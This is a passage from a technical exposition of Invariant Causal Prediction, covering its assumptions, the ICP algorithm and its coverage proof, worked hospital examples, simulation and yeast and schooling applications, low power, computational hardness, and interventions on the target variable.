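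When an unrecorded variable affects both Y and its parent, a more distant ancestor can have a more stable relationship with Y than the parent does. Suppose towns differ only in crowding, crowding affects severity only through exposure, and an unrecorded frailty raises both exposure and severity. Exposure is then a collider between crowding and frailty. Among people with the same exposure, those from uncrowded towns tend to be frailer, so the distribution of severity given exposure differs between towns, while the distribution given crowding does not. Peters and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which the observed parent of Y fails the invariance condition and a more distant ancestor meets it.

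Barboza and colleagues also simulated such changes. They generated streams of 20,000 cases from three hand-drawn graphs, changed something every 2,000 cases, and measured the accuracy of a decision tree that kept learning from the stream. Shifts in a common cause lowered the accuracy even though the mechanism of Y had not changed, and lowered it more when the relations were nonlinear. Three graphs are too few to tell how common or how large such losses are in practice.

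Selection of cases by Y changes the conditional distribution without touching any mechanism. Suppose that one hospital admits only patients with severity above 0, and another only those above 1. The mean severity of the recorded patients is then as follows:

| Exposure X1 | Everyone | Severity above 0 | Severity above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0.37 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.29 |

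The disease is the same in both hospitals, but their records show different relations between exposure and severity. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) quotes the condition for recovering P(Y | X) from selected cases, which comes from work by Bareinboim and co-authors. Under standard assumptions, this is possible if and only if Y is independent of selection given X. We can therefore recover P(Y | X) if the hospital admits patients by exposure, but not if it admits them by severity or by the blood reading.

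Economists have known about this problem since the 1970s. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes James Heckman's model of female labor supply, which he estimated from 2,253 working women interviewed in 1967. The sample left out women who did not work, but a model of labor supply also has to explain the decision to work. A larger sample of working women would have reduced random error but not selection bias.

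A version of this problem arises in medical prediction when doctors order a test only for some patients. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) expresses the distribution of Y in the whole population as a weighted average of the distributions for tested and untested patients with the same features. The distribution for untested patients is unobserved, so the records cannot show how far off the model is.

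With feedback through Y, the noise again depends on the parents. Suppose people stay at home as they become ill, so that X1 := Z − 0.5Y, where Z has mean zero and is independent of U. Solving this together with Y := X1 + U gives

X1 = (2Z − U)/3

so exposure now contains the noise of Y. The regression slope of Y on X1 is 0.4 if Z has variance 1 and about 0.82 if it has variance 4, even though the equation for Y is the same in both cases. Peters and colleagues allow some cycles among the other variables but none that include Y. With cycles it is not even certain that the equations have a solution, as Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, notes, and the analyst has to assume that one exists and is unique. If the records are detailed enough, dating the variables can remove the loop. Yesterday's severity affects today's exposure, and it joins the list of possible parents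 of today's severity.

A direct intervention on Y, such as a drug that halves the effect of exposure, changes f or the distribution of N. Conditioning on other variables cannot block the arrow E → Y, so under faithfulness no feature set is invariant. If Y has no effects among the features, the feature distribution stays the same, and a hospital that monitors only the features of incoming patients will not detect the change.

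Features that are effects of Y can help when the mechanism of Y changes. In the graph where Y had observed effects, the decision tree of Barboza and colleagues lost little accuracy when that mechanism changed and the relations were linear, but it lost a lot when they cut the arrow from Y to one of those effects. Methods for handling interventions on Y build on this advantage of effect features.

### What the argument assumes about Y

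The premises and the ways they fail lead to five assumptions. A parent of Y missing from the features counts as part of the noise.

| Assumption about Y | What domain knowledge can check | What data can check |
|---|---|---|
| Y depends on its parents through the same function in every environment | Whether anyone has changed the treatment, definition or recording of Y | Can contradict it if no feature set is invariant, but cannot confirm it |
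| The noise of Y has the same distribution in every environment | Whether known unmeasured causes differ, such as the strain of a pathogen | The same, and a failure may look like a changed function |
| Y and its parents have no hidden common cause | Whether someone assigned the parents at random | Usually nothing within one environment |
| Y does not affect its own parents | Whether the parents took their values before Y did | Little, unless the data record the order of events |
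| Given the parents, a case's entry into the data does not depend on Y | Rules for admission, testing and follow-up | Nothing from the selected cases alone, though an unselected sample can reveal it |

The assumptions do not include linearity, normal distributions, a known graph or knowledge of which interventions took place. They also allow the mechanisms of the other variables to change.

Peters and colleagues write that analysts can often verify that no intervention acted on Y. This claim is most convincing for laboratory work. In their yeast data, each experiment deleted one known gene, so they could leave out the experiment that deleted the gene they wanted to predict. They note that even these deletions may affect genes other than the intended one. Hospitals rarely have a comparable record of changes in how a disease develops or how doctors treat it.

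Data from several environments can show that something on the list is wrong, but usually not which item. Data from a single environment show even less. The residuals of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with the features by construction. If all variables are jointly normal, the residuals are also independent of the features, so they can't reveal a hidden common cause. Ni explains that with other distributions, residuals can be uncorrelated with a feature and still depend on it, and this dependence can reveal a wrong model.

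P(Y | X) can also appear to change when it hasn't. Barboza and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each stretch of their data streams and compared its predictions with those of the regression fitted to the first stretch. The difference grew even when they had changed only the distribution of a variable without parents, probably partly because simple models may need refitting under covariate shift.

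### New environments and unseen values

The mechanism of Y may still change at deployment even if it is invariant across the training environments. A test for invariance compares only the environments in the data. If these are hospitals, a drug that none of them used could change the mechanism of Y in a new hospital. Kühne and colleagues note that even infinite data from the training environments would not rule this out. The analyst must therefore assume that the mechanism will also hold in the new environment, and justify this with knowledge of the disease and the hospital.

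The other limit is that the parents may take values at deployment that never occurred in training. Suppose severity rises with exposure up to 2 and then levels off, and no training patient had an exposure above 2. A straight line fits these patients well, but for a patient with exposure 5 it predicts a severity of 5, when the true average is 2. P(Y | X1) has not changed, but the training data contain no information about it for exposures above 2. According to Kühne and colleagues, this problem does not arise if the conditional mean is continuous and every value of the features at deployment lies within the range that the training environments cover together. Outside that range, prediction depends on an assumption about the shape of the function.

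The same limit applies to comparisons between environments. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, points out that invariance is meaningful only for feature values that occur in all the environments compared. Large differences between environments help reveal which relations are stable, but leave fewer shared values at which to compare those relations.

### Invariant sets that are not sets of causes

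The proof runs from causes to invariance and not back. Bühlmann notes that it leaves open which other feature sets are invariant, and the two-feature example already has several:

| What differs between the environments | Invariant feature sets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | the empty set, {X1}, {X2}, {X1, X2} |
| Exposure (v) only | {X1}, {X1, X2} |
| The instrument (s²) only | the empty set, {X1} |
| Both | {X1} |

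If only exposure differs, the distribution of Y given both features does not change, so {X1, X2} is invariant even though X2 is an effect of Y. If only the instrument differs, the overall distribution of severity does not change, so the empty set is invariant too. Only {X1}, the set of Y's parents, appears in every row.

We cannot tell causes from effects by the form of the equation either. Peters and colleagues prove that for any invariant set S we can write Y = g(X_S, ε), where ε is independent of X_S, and g and the distribution of ε are the same in every environment. For example, when s² = 1 and only exposure changes, Y equals (X1 + X2)/2 plus independent noise of variance 0.5. This has the form of a structural equation, but setting X2 to another value would not change Y.

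Two rules from *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020) describe how interventions narrow the choice. If the environments include a direct intervention on a parent of Y, every stable set contains that parent. If they include a direct intervention on a child of Y, no stable set contains that child or any of its descendants. ("Stable" here means that the graph itself guarantees the invariance.)

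A feature that is neither a parent nor an effect of Y is harder to exclude. Once the parents are known, it adds no information about Y, so including it does not change the conditional distribution. Patel shows that if the environments are varied enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all parents of Y and no descendants. The parents are then the smallest invariant set. The environments must be varied enough to show that sets containing a descendant of Y are not invariant, and that sets lacking a parent are not invariant. Either condition can fail without the other. Both require that the effects of different changes do not cancel, which Patel says cannot be checked from data. In his simulations with eight features and eight random models, a test accepted 92% to 100% of the sets made up of the parents and one irrelevant feature.

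Including an effect of Y in an invariant set can improve prediction. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in patient populations with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom appears. If the other symptom appears the same way in both populations, then it and the causes form an invariant set, which may predict much better than the causes alone.

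*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) calls the most informative set of this kind the stable blanket. It contains the parents of Y, the children of Y that no intervention affects directly or through another child, and the other parents of those children. The paper proves that predicting from the stable blanket is at least as accurate as predicting from the parents in every environment its assumptions allow. In the two-feature example, when only exposure changes and s² = 1, the stable blanket is {X1, X2}, and predicting from it gives an error of 0.5 instead of 1.

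This advantage depends on the invariance of {X1, X2}, which requires that the mechanism of Y stays fixed and that nobody replaces the instrument. The invariance of {X1} requires only the first condition. An analyst whose training hospitals all used the same instrument has no evidence against using X2, but if the next hospital's instrument has s² = 9, the error rises from 0.5 to 2.5. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) uses the term "pragmatic direct causes" for the features that remain in this situation, some of which may be effects of Y. They are safe to treat as causes for prediction only if future interventions act on the same variables as past ones.

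## How Invariant Causal Prediction searches for causes

Several feature sets can be invariant, and some may contain effects of Y. But as long as the mechanism of Y stays fixed, the set of Y's parents is invariant, so a feature that belongs to every invariant set must be a parent. ICP turns this argument into a statistical procedure.

### The algorithm

The analyst supplies data on Y and p features, a label that gives the environment of each case, and an error level α, such as 0.05. The procedure of Peters and colleagues then has three steps:

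1. Test each of the 2ᵖ feature sets, including the empty set, for invariance at level α. The sets that the test does not reject are the accepted sets.
2. Output the intersection of the accepted sets, which contains the features that appear in all of them.
3. For each accepted set, fit a regression to the pooled data and compute a confidence interval for each coefficient. A feature outside the set gets a coefficient of exactly zero. The final interval for a feature is the union of its intervals over all accepted sets.

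For example, if the accepted sets are {age, smoking} and {smoking, diet}, the output is {smoking}. An empty output means that ICP has not identified any causes of Y, not that Y has none. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016), the journal version of the 2015 paper, also defines the output as empty if the test rejects every set.

### Testing one feature set

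For linear models, the null hypothesis for a set S is that there are coefficients γ, equal to zero outside S, and a single noise distribution F such that in every environment e

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ, where εᵉ has distribution F and is independent of the features in S

Because the noise is independent of the features in S, γ must be the vector of least-squares coefficients in every environment. The hypothesis therefore implies that regressing Y on S gives the same coefficients and residual variance in every environment. Peters and colleagues test only these two consequences. Both hold whenever the full hypothesis is true, so a test that rarely rejects them when they hold also rarely rejects the full hypothesis when it is true.

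Their more exact test adapts one that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. For each environment e, it fits the regression to the cases from all other environments, predicts Y for the nₑ cases in e, and collects the prediction errors in a vector D. If the noise is normal and the hypothesis holds, then

DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂² nₑ) follows an F distribution with nₑ and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom

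Here n₋ₑ is the number of cases outside e, |S| is the number of features in S, and σ̂² is the residual variance of the fitted regression. The matrix Σ accounts for the noise in the new cases and the uncertainty in the coefficients. The statistic is roughly the average squared error in e divided by the expected squared error, so it should be close to 1. Suppose we fit a regression on the blood reading alone in a hospital with v = s² = 1 and use it in one with v = 4. The expected squared error rises from 0.67 to 1, and in large samples the statistic is close to 1.5. ICP rejects S if the p-value for any environment is below α divided by the number of environments.

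The faster test fits a single regression to the pooled data. It then compares each environment's residuals with those from all the other environments, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances, and corrects for the number of comparisons. The test is approximate because it ignores the sampling error in the coefficients. It is easy to adapt to other models, such as logistic regression, where the analyst can check whether the mean residual is the same in every environment.

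*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* points out that comparing residuals, though faster, can miss a change in the coefficients. Suppose Y = X + noise in one environment and Y = −X + noise in another of the same size, and X has mean zero and the same variance in both. The pooled slope is zero, so the residuals are the values of Y, which have the same mean and variance in both environments. The test therefore accepts {X} even though the slope has changed sign.

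### Why the output contains only parents

Let S* be the set of parents of Y, and let Ŝ be ICP's output. The theorem of Peters and colleagues states that

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is short:

1. Under the fixed-mechanism assumption, and with noise that is independent of the parents, the null hypothesis is true for S*.
2. A valid test at level α rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, so it accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α.
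3. Whenever the test accepts S*, S* is one of the sets in the intersection. An intersection is contained in each of its members, so Ŝ ⊆ S*.

The event in step 2 therefore guarantees the event in step 3, which must have at least the same probability.

ICP may run thousands of tests, but the proof requires only that the test of S* correctly accepts it, so ICP needs no correction for the number of feature sets. If ICP wrongly accepts other sets, as in the example where the slope changed sign, the intersection can only get smaller. If it wrongly rejects an invariant set other than S*, the intersection may get larger, but it cannot extend beyond S* as long as S* is accepted.

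The union of the confidence intervals can miss the true coefficients only if the test rejects S* or the intervals computed for S* miss them. Each happens with probability at most α, so the union covers the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

A procedure that always returned the empty set would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee that ICP will find anything. Whether ICP finds the parents depends on how the environments differ and how much data there is.

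### Three hospitals

In the two-feature example, exposure X1 causes severity Y, which causes the blood reading X2. Suppose there are three hospitals. Hospital A has v = 1 and s² = 1, hospital B has more varied exposure (v = 4, s² = 1), and hospital C has a noisier instrument (v = 1, s² = 4). With unlimited data, the regressions give these results:

| Features in S | | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
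| none | residual variance | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| X1 | coefficient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | residual variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | coefficient | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| | residual variance | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| X1 and X2 | coefficients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| | residual variance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

ICP accepts a set if its entries agree in all the hospitals that the analyst includes:

| Hospitals | Accepted sets | Output |
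|---|---|---|
| A only | all four | empty |
| A and B | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} |
| A and C | the empty set, {X1} | empty |
| B and C | {X1} | {X1} |
| A, B and C | {X1} | {X1} |

With A and B, ICP correctly identifies exposure as a cause, even though the accepted set {X1, X2} contains an effect. The size of the causal effect is less certain because the coefficient of X1 is 1 in one accepted set and 0.5 in the other, and the combined interval has to cover both, however many patients there are. The interval for X2 runs from zero to about 0.5.

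With only hospitals A and C, the empty set is invariant, so the intersection of the invariant sets is empty. More patients would not help, because the two hospitals differ only in something that happens after Y. Adding hospital B solves the problem. With unlimited data, adding environments can add features to the output but not remove them, provided that the mechanism of Y is the same in the new environments.

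### When ICP finds every parent

For linear models with normal noise, no hidden variables and one environment without interventions, Peters and colleagues prove that each of the following conditions is enough for ICP to find all the parents with unlimited data:

- For every feature there is an environment in which a do-intervention acts on that feature alone and sets it to a value other than its usual mean.
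- For every feature there is an environment in which an intervention acts on that feature's noise alone and changes its variance or its mean.
- A single additional environment changes the noise of all features at once, by independent random factors or shifts. The theorem requires the factors to come from a continuous distribution.

The proof for do-interventions shows why each feature needs its own experiment. If an accepted set lacked a parent of Y, its residual would equal the noise of Y plus a weighted sum of features, with at least one nonzero weight. Among the features with nonzero weights, at least one is not an ancestor of any of the others. The environment that sets only this feature to a new value changes the mean of its contribution but leaves the distribution of the rest of the sum unchanged. The mean of the residual therefore changes, which contradicts the invariance of the set.

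The condition on the mean excludes cases where effects cancel. Suppose Y := X2 + X3 + U and X3 := −X2 + N, where N has the same distribution as X2. X2 cancels, so Y = N + U. If an experimenter sets X2 to zero, Y is still N + U. Setting X3 to zero instead makes Y equal to X2 + U, which has the same distribution. X2 and X3 both cause Y, but neither experiment changes Y's distribution, so ICP returns the empty set.

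A single intervention can identify all the parents of Y if it acts on the right variable. Call a parent of Y the youngest if no directed path leads from it to another parent. If every other parent has an arrow into the youngest one, a single environment with an intervention on the youngest parent is enough. This holds with probability one when the model's coefficients and noise variances are drawn from a continuous distribution, which again excludes exact cancellation. An intervention on a descendant of Y only rules out that descendant as a parent, as in hospital C.

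Peter Thwaites, who opened the published discussion of the paper by Peters and colleagues, objected to this list, asking why the interventions should be of these types if the analyst does not know what they were. He gave the example of a rule that turns a sprinkler on in summer and off when it rains in other seasons, which adds an arrow to the graph instead of removing one.

A later result largely answers this objection. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, worked out ICP's output with unlimited data for any graph without hidden variables or cycles, assuming faithfulness and no arrow from the environment node E to Y. A parent of Y is in the output if and only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

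- E has an arrow into it.
- It is a parent of some ancestor of Y into which E has an arrow.

The output is PA(Y) ∩ (CH(E) ∪ PA(AN(Y) ∩ CH(E))), where PA, CH and AN denote parents, children and ancestors. It depends on where the interventions act, not on their type.

With this formula, ICP can also easily miss a parent. If towns differ only in crowding, which affects severity only through exposure, {crowding} and {exposure} are both invariant but share no feature, so the output is empty. This output is cautious, because data from the observed environments cannot show whether the direct or the more distant cause will stay invariant when someone intervenes on the direct one, as Philip Dawid pointed out with a similar case in the same discussion.

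### Choosing the environments

The analyst partly chooses the environments in a data set. Merging two environments preserves the coverage guarantee, because if P(Y | parents of Y) is the same in two hospitals, it is also the same in their combined records. Merging gives each test more cases, but it can also hide the differences that ICP needs. It was necessary in the yeast data that Peters and colleagues analysed, because each deletion experiment gave a single observation, which is too little to test on its own.

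An analyst can also split a single data set into environments by the value of some variable. The guarantee still holds if that variable is not Y or a descendant of Y, because a non-descendant gives no further information about Y once Y's parents are known. In the hospital example, the analyst could split patients by home district, provided that district affects severity only through exposure. Splitting by the blood reading would sort patients partly by severity, so even {X1} would no longer be invariant.

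Peters and colleagues suggest trying several groupings if it is unclear which to use. The analyst then has to lower α to allow for the extra attempts.

### When the model is wrong

The coverage theorem requires the null hypothesis to be true for the parents of Y. An unrecorded common cause of Y and one of its parents can make that hypothesis false, as frailty did in the towns that differed in crowding. In that example, {crowding} and {crowding, exposure} are invariant but {exposure} is not, so ICP returns crowding, an indirect cause of severity.

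Peters and colleagues prove that such errors are limited. Under faithfulness and with unlimited data, the output contains only ancestors of Y, even if there are hidden variables. The proof starts from any invariant set that contains non-ancestors of Y. At least one of these non-ancestors has no directed path to any other member of the set. Removing it does not open a path between E and Y, so the smaller set is also invariant. Repeating this step produces an invariant set that contains only ancestors. The output is the intersection of all invariant sets, so it too contains only ancestors. If no set is invariant, as when the environment acts directly on Y, the output is empty.

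The protection is weaker with limited data. When a model is wrong, the test rejects more sets, so the intersection of the remaining sets tends to be larger. A single badly fitting set may pass by chance when the test rejects all the others, and ICP then labels all of its features as causes. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues therefore made no prediction unless at least one set had a p-value above 0.1.

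The linear model is also wrong when the relation is curved. If severity rises with exposure and then levels off, the best straight line has a lower slope in a heavily exposed town, and the linear test rejects the true parent. Without linearity, the null hypothesis for S is that Y is independent of the environment given the features in S, meaning that the distribution of Y given those features is the same in any two environments wherever both distributions are defined. Any valid test of conditional independence can replace the linear test without changing the proof of the coverage theorem.

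Finding a good test is harder. As Mogensen and colleagues note, Shah and Peters showed in 2020 that for continuous features no general test of conditional independence can both control its error rate and have useful power. The analyst therefore has to restrict the possible functions, for instance by assuming that the target is a smooth function of the features plus noise. The analyst can then fit a flexible regression to the pooled data and compare the residuals between environments. Patel points out that kernel measures of dependence, a common tool for such tests, lose power as the number of features grows. Other researchers have since published nonlinear versions of ICP and, in 2025, a version for categorical, count and censored outcomes.

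### Simulations

Peters and colleagues simulated 100 settings with 1,000 data sets each. The models were linear with normal noise and had 5 to 40 variables, and each data set contained 100 to 500 cases from each of two environments. In the second environment, the noise of one or more randomly chosen variables had a different variance, and in some settings the coefficients also changed. Y could be one of the changed variables, so some of the data violated the fixed-mechanism assumption.

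The share of data sets in which ICP selected at least one variable that was not a parent stayed at or below the chosen limit of 0.05. For each of the other methods, this share reached 0.4 or more in some settings. Those methods have no error guarantee, so the comparison mainly shows how much difference the guarantee makes.

The methods ranked differently on exact recovery of the parents. LiNGAM did best in 54 settings and ICP in 23. GIES, which searches over whole causal graphs, did best in 14 when given the variables that the interventions had changed. GES, a related search that treats all data as observational, did best in 3.

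LiNGAM's success is surprising. As Ni explains, the method finds the direction of an arrow by using the fact that, when the noise is not normal, only regression in the causal direction leaves residuals independent of the predictor. The simulated noise was normal in each environment, but pooling environments with different variances produced a non-normal mixture, which LiNGAM could use. The pooled data also violated LiNGAM's assumption that the noise terms are independent of one another, since all the changes came with the same switch of environment. No theorem covers this use of the method. It seems that the data contained more information about the causes than ICP extracts, and that an analyst who uses ICP misses some discoveries in exchange for a known error rate.

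Some of the randomly chosen variables had no parents, and a method that often returns the empty set gets those cases right. ICP's score for exact recovery therefore probably overstates how often it finds causes that exist.

### Gene deletions in yeast

The yeast data come from Kemmeren and co-authors (2014), who measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of unmodified yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The deletions let us test ICP's predictions. If ICP names gene 5954 as a cause of gene 4710, we can check whether gene 4710 has unusual activity in the strain without gene 5954.

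Peters and colleagues used the unmodified samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They divided the strains into three groups and predicted the effects of each deletion without using data from that strain's group. For each gene Y, they used boosting, a regression method, to choose ten candidate causes, then tested sets of up to three candidates with the residual test. They set α to 0.01, corrected for the 1,479 deleted genes, and kept only results that named a single cause.

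This produced eight pairs of genes that they could check. They counted a pair as correct if deleting the predicted cause moved the other gene into the lowest or highest 1% of its normal range. Six of the eight were correct, while only 9.2% of all pairs met the same criterion. Eight independent random guesses would include at least six correct pairs about once in 70,000 attempts. No rival method had more than two correct pairs among its eight strongest predictions.

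| Version of ICP | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Residual test, best set needs p > 0.1 | 6 of 8 |
| The same, with candidates chosen by the Lasso | 5 of 8 |
| Residual test, best set needs p > 0.01 | 9 of 21 |
| The same, with candidates chosen by the Lasso | 8 of 17 |
| Chow test, best set needs p > 0.1 | 3 of 4 |
| Chow test, best set needs p > 0.01 | 6 of 7 |

The Lasso is a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. Every version did much better than chance, but the share of correct pairs varied widely with choices that the theory leaves open. Two errors in eight is also far more than expected at α = 0.01. Peters and colleagues list possible reasons, including hidden variables, nonlinear relations, deletions that disturbed other parts of the cell, and true effects that their criterion missed.

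The criterion cannot separate direct from indirect effects, so the study shows that ICP finds ancestors, but not whether they are parents. It also shows that ICP finds few effects, although roughly 840,000 of the about 9 million possible pairs of a deleted gene and another gene would count as correct.

### Schooling

In the other application, Peters and colleagues looked for the reasons some American teenagers go on to earn a bachelor's degree. The data cover 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 high schools, with 13 attributes for each pupil, such as test scores, family income and parents' education. They split the pupils into two environments at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles, and used logistic regression with the residual test.

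ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets. It rejected the empty set because the share of pupils who earned a degree differed between those who lived near a college and those who lived further away. Only two of the 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. A high test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

The statisticians who discussed the paper were not impressed by this example. Tyler VanderWeele called the effect of test scores hardly surprising and challenged the field to find a result in social science that is neither trivial nor absurd. Peng Ding and Avi Feller expected all 13 attributes to be causes, in which case naming two of them adds little.

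Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton questioned splitting the data by distance to college. Labor economists have long used distance as an influence on whether people attend college, but ICP needs it to have no direct effect on getting a degree. If it had one, no feature set should be invariant. The 1,565 accepted sets could mean that there is no direct effect, or equally that the test, an undemanding comparison of mean residuals in two groups, was too weak to detect one.

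### Low power

ICP makes few discoveries for several reasons. Some come from the environments, as with hospitals A and C, and no amount of data can remove them. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, write that ICP's output easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions.

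ICP can also return nothing for statistical reasons. Suppose two hospitals differ only slightly in exposure, with v = 1 in one and v = 1.2 in the other, so the variance of severity is 2 in the first and 2.2 in the second. With 100 patients per hospital, a test of equal variances at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 8% of the time. The rest of the time, ICP accepts the empty set and returns nothing. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 3,500 patients per hospital.

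Correlated features make the causes harder to find, because a set with the wrong feature can look almost as invariant as a set with the right one. Wenliang Pan and Canhong Wen, who also commented on the paper, simulated ten features, three of which were parents of Y. ICP found fewer of the parents as correlation between neighbouring features rose from 0 to 0.9.

The intersection makes ICP especially sensitive to low power. ICP omits a parent from its output if the test fails to reject just one of the sets that lack it, and each parent is missing from half of all the sets.

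Invariant ancestry search, by Mogensen and colleagues, aims to discover more variables than ICP by searching for ancestors of Y, not only its direct causes. It looks for minimal invariant sets, which stop being invariant if any features are removed, and outputs their union. In the crowding example, the minimal sets are {crowding} and {exposure}, so the output contains both. With unlimited data and under faithfulness, the output contains only ancestors of Y and includes everything that ICP finds.

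The union has a weaker guarantee than ICP. If the test wrongly accepts a set, ICP's output shrinks, but the union may gain a feature that is not a cause at all. The method therefore needs a test with high power and a correction for the number of sets. On the yeast data, it named 23 pairs, of which 7 were correct, while ICP named 8, of which 6 were correct. A stricter threshold for rejecting the empty set raised the share of correct pairs above 80%, but left five pairs or fewer.

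*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming* keeps ICP's goal but replaces its residual test with an invariance score, which measures how much the regression coefficients and the average squared error differ between environments. The score can therefore detect a slope that changes sign, which the residual test can miss. In experiments on simulated data and on measurements from a controlled physical system, this method had higher power than ICP and still controlled the error rate. This shows that part of ICP's low power comes from the residual test and could be avoided.

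### The cost of the search

The number of feature sets doubles with each additional feature. Thirteen features give 8,192 sets, and 30 give more than a billion. In *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), the full search took roughly twice as long for each added variable. A greedy search, which builds up a set step by step and never reconsiders a rejected step, was much faster but recovered the exact set of parents less often. Neither search was reliable with nine variables and 600 cases per environment.

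ICP can stop the search early if it tests the empty set first and accepts it, or once it has accepted two sets with no feature in common. In either case, the output is empty regardless of the remaining tests. ICP can return a non-empty output only after testing all the sets.

Peters and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. If Y has at most s parents, the analyst needs to test only sets of up to s features, and the number of such sets grows roughly like pˢ. The analyst can also first screen for features that help predict Y in the pooled data. If the screening keeps all parents with probability at least 1 − α, the probability that the output contains only parents of Y is at least 1 − 2α.

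A good choice for such a screen is the Markov boundary of Y, which consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. Mogensen and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, ICP restricted to this boundary finds every parent that the full search would find, and sometimes more. In the crowding example, the boundary contains only exposure, so the screen excludes crowding and ICP returns exposure instead of nothing.

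*Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) reduces the number of tests by also using prediction error. Among all feature sets without descendants of Y, the parents predict Y with the smallest error. Exposure therefore predicts severity better than crowding does, even though both are invariant. The restriction is needed because an invariant set that contains an effect of Y, such as {X1, X2} in hospitals A and B, can predict Y better than the parents.

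Gu and colleagues showed that even a cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid an exponential search in every case. They studied an easier task than ICP's, with only two environments and no sampling error, because the algorithm receives the exact variances and covariances. It only has to decide whether any non-empty feature set has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. They proved that this problem is NP-hard by translating logical puzzles known to be hard into questions about invariant sets. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of features.

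The problem remains hard, by a slightly different argument, when the environments are varied enough to determine the answer. It also remains hard when the whole distribution of Y given the features must be invariant, as in ICP. In this sense, finding invariant relations is fundamentally harder than finding associations, since ordinary regression finds the best linear predictor with a single matrix calculation.

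However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases may be easier. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming* takes advantage of this by changing the order of the search, an idea it adopts from Martinet et al. (2022). ICP outputs a feature exactly when every accepted set contains it. For each feature, the method therefore looks for the most invariant set that does not contain it. If even this set is clearly not invariant, the feature must be a parent. The method searches with branch and bound, an optimization technique that discards large groups of sets without examining each one and can certify how close the best set found so far is to the optimum. The search may still take exponential time in the worst case.

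Gu and colleagues relax the problem by adding a penalty to pooled regression that is larger for features whose usefulness varies more between environments. To compute the penalties, their method checks only small groups of features, up to a size the analyst sets. When the dependence between the features is simple enough, small groups suffice for the estimate to reach the causal coefficients exactly. Otherwise, the groups may have to include all the features, and computation time again grows exponentially with the number of features.

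## Prediction when the mechanism of Y itself changes

ICP's guarantee holds only if no environment changes the mechanism of Y, even with a faster search. Suppose hospital D has the same exposure mix and instrument as hospital A, so v = s² = 1, but a new strain of the pathogen raises every patient's severity by m = 2. Its equation for severity is then Y := X1 + 2 + U.

### How ICP responds to an intervention on Y

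The environment node E now has an arrow into Y, which no feature set can block, so under faithfulness no set is invariant. With unlimited data from A and D, the regressions have the same slopes and residual variances in both hospitals, but every intercept differs:

| Features in S | Intercept in A | Intercept in D |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
| X1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| X1 and X2 | 0 | 1 |

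ICP rejects all four sets and returns the empty set. Peters and colleagues point out that the coverage guarantee still holds, because an empty output contains no false causes, but ICP has no power to find the true ones. The analyst can at least distinguish this result from the empty output for hospitals A and C, where the test accepted the empty set. If the test rejects every set, some part of the model is wrong, though not necessarily the assumption about Y's mechanism.

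ICP gives no answer only if the test has enough power to reject every set. {X2} has the smallest difference in the table, because the blood reading rises with severity and so accounts for most of the change. With 20 patients per hospital, a t-test of the mean residuals at the 5% level would almost always reject the empty set and {X1}, but it would accept {X2} in more than half of all samples. ICP would then identify the blood reading, an effect of severity, as its cause. With 100 patients per hospital, this would hardly ever happen.

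If two changes cancel, ICP can return the wrong set however large the sample. Suppose the instrument in hospital D also reads 1 too high. The regression of Y on X2 then has a slope of 2/3, an intercept of zero and the same scatter in both hospitals. {X2} is exactly invariant and the other three sets are not, so ICP returns {X2}. Faithfulness excludes such coincidences, and the theorem that ICP returns only ancestors of Y depends on it. A further hospital where the two changes did not cancel would expose the error.

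### Allowing for a few interventions on Y

ICP can still find causes of Y if interventions on Y occurred in only a few environments, even when we don't know which environments those are. Peters and colleagues assume that there are at most V such environments, where V is much smaller than the total number. They weaken the null hypothesis for a set S so that the distribution of Y given S has to be the same only within some group that contains all but at most V of the environments. ICP tests S in every such group and rejects it only if it fails in all of them.

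One of the groups consists of the environments where nobody intervened on Y. The parents of Y are invariant in that group, and the rest of the coverage proof is the same as before.

The relaxation takes more computing time and reduces statistical power. With ten hospitals and V = 2, there are 56 groups to test for each feature set, so a set that is not invariant has 56 chances to pass. In the earlier example, nobody intervened on Y in hospitals A, B or C, and ordinary ICP returned {X1}. With V = 1, a set needs to be invariant across only two of the three hospitals. The empty set is invariant across A and C, so ICP now returns the empty set.

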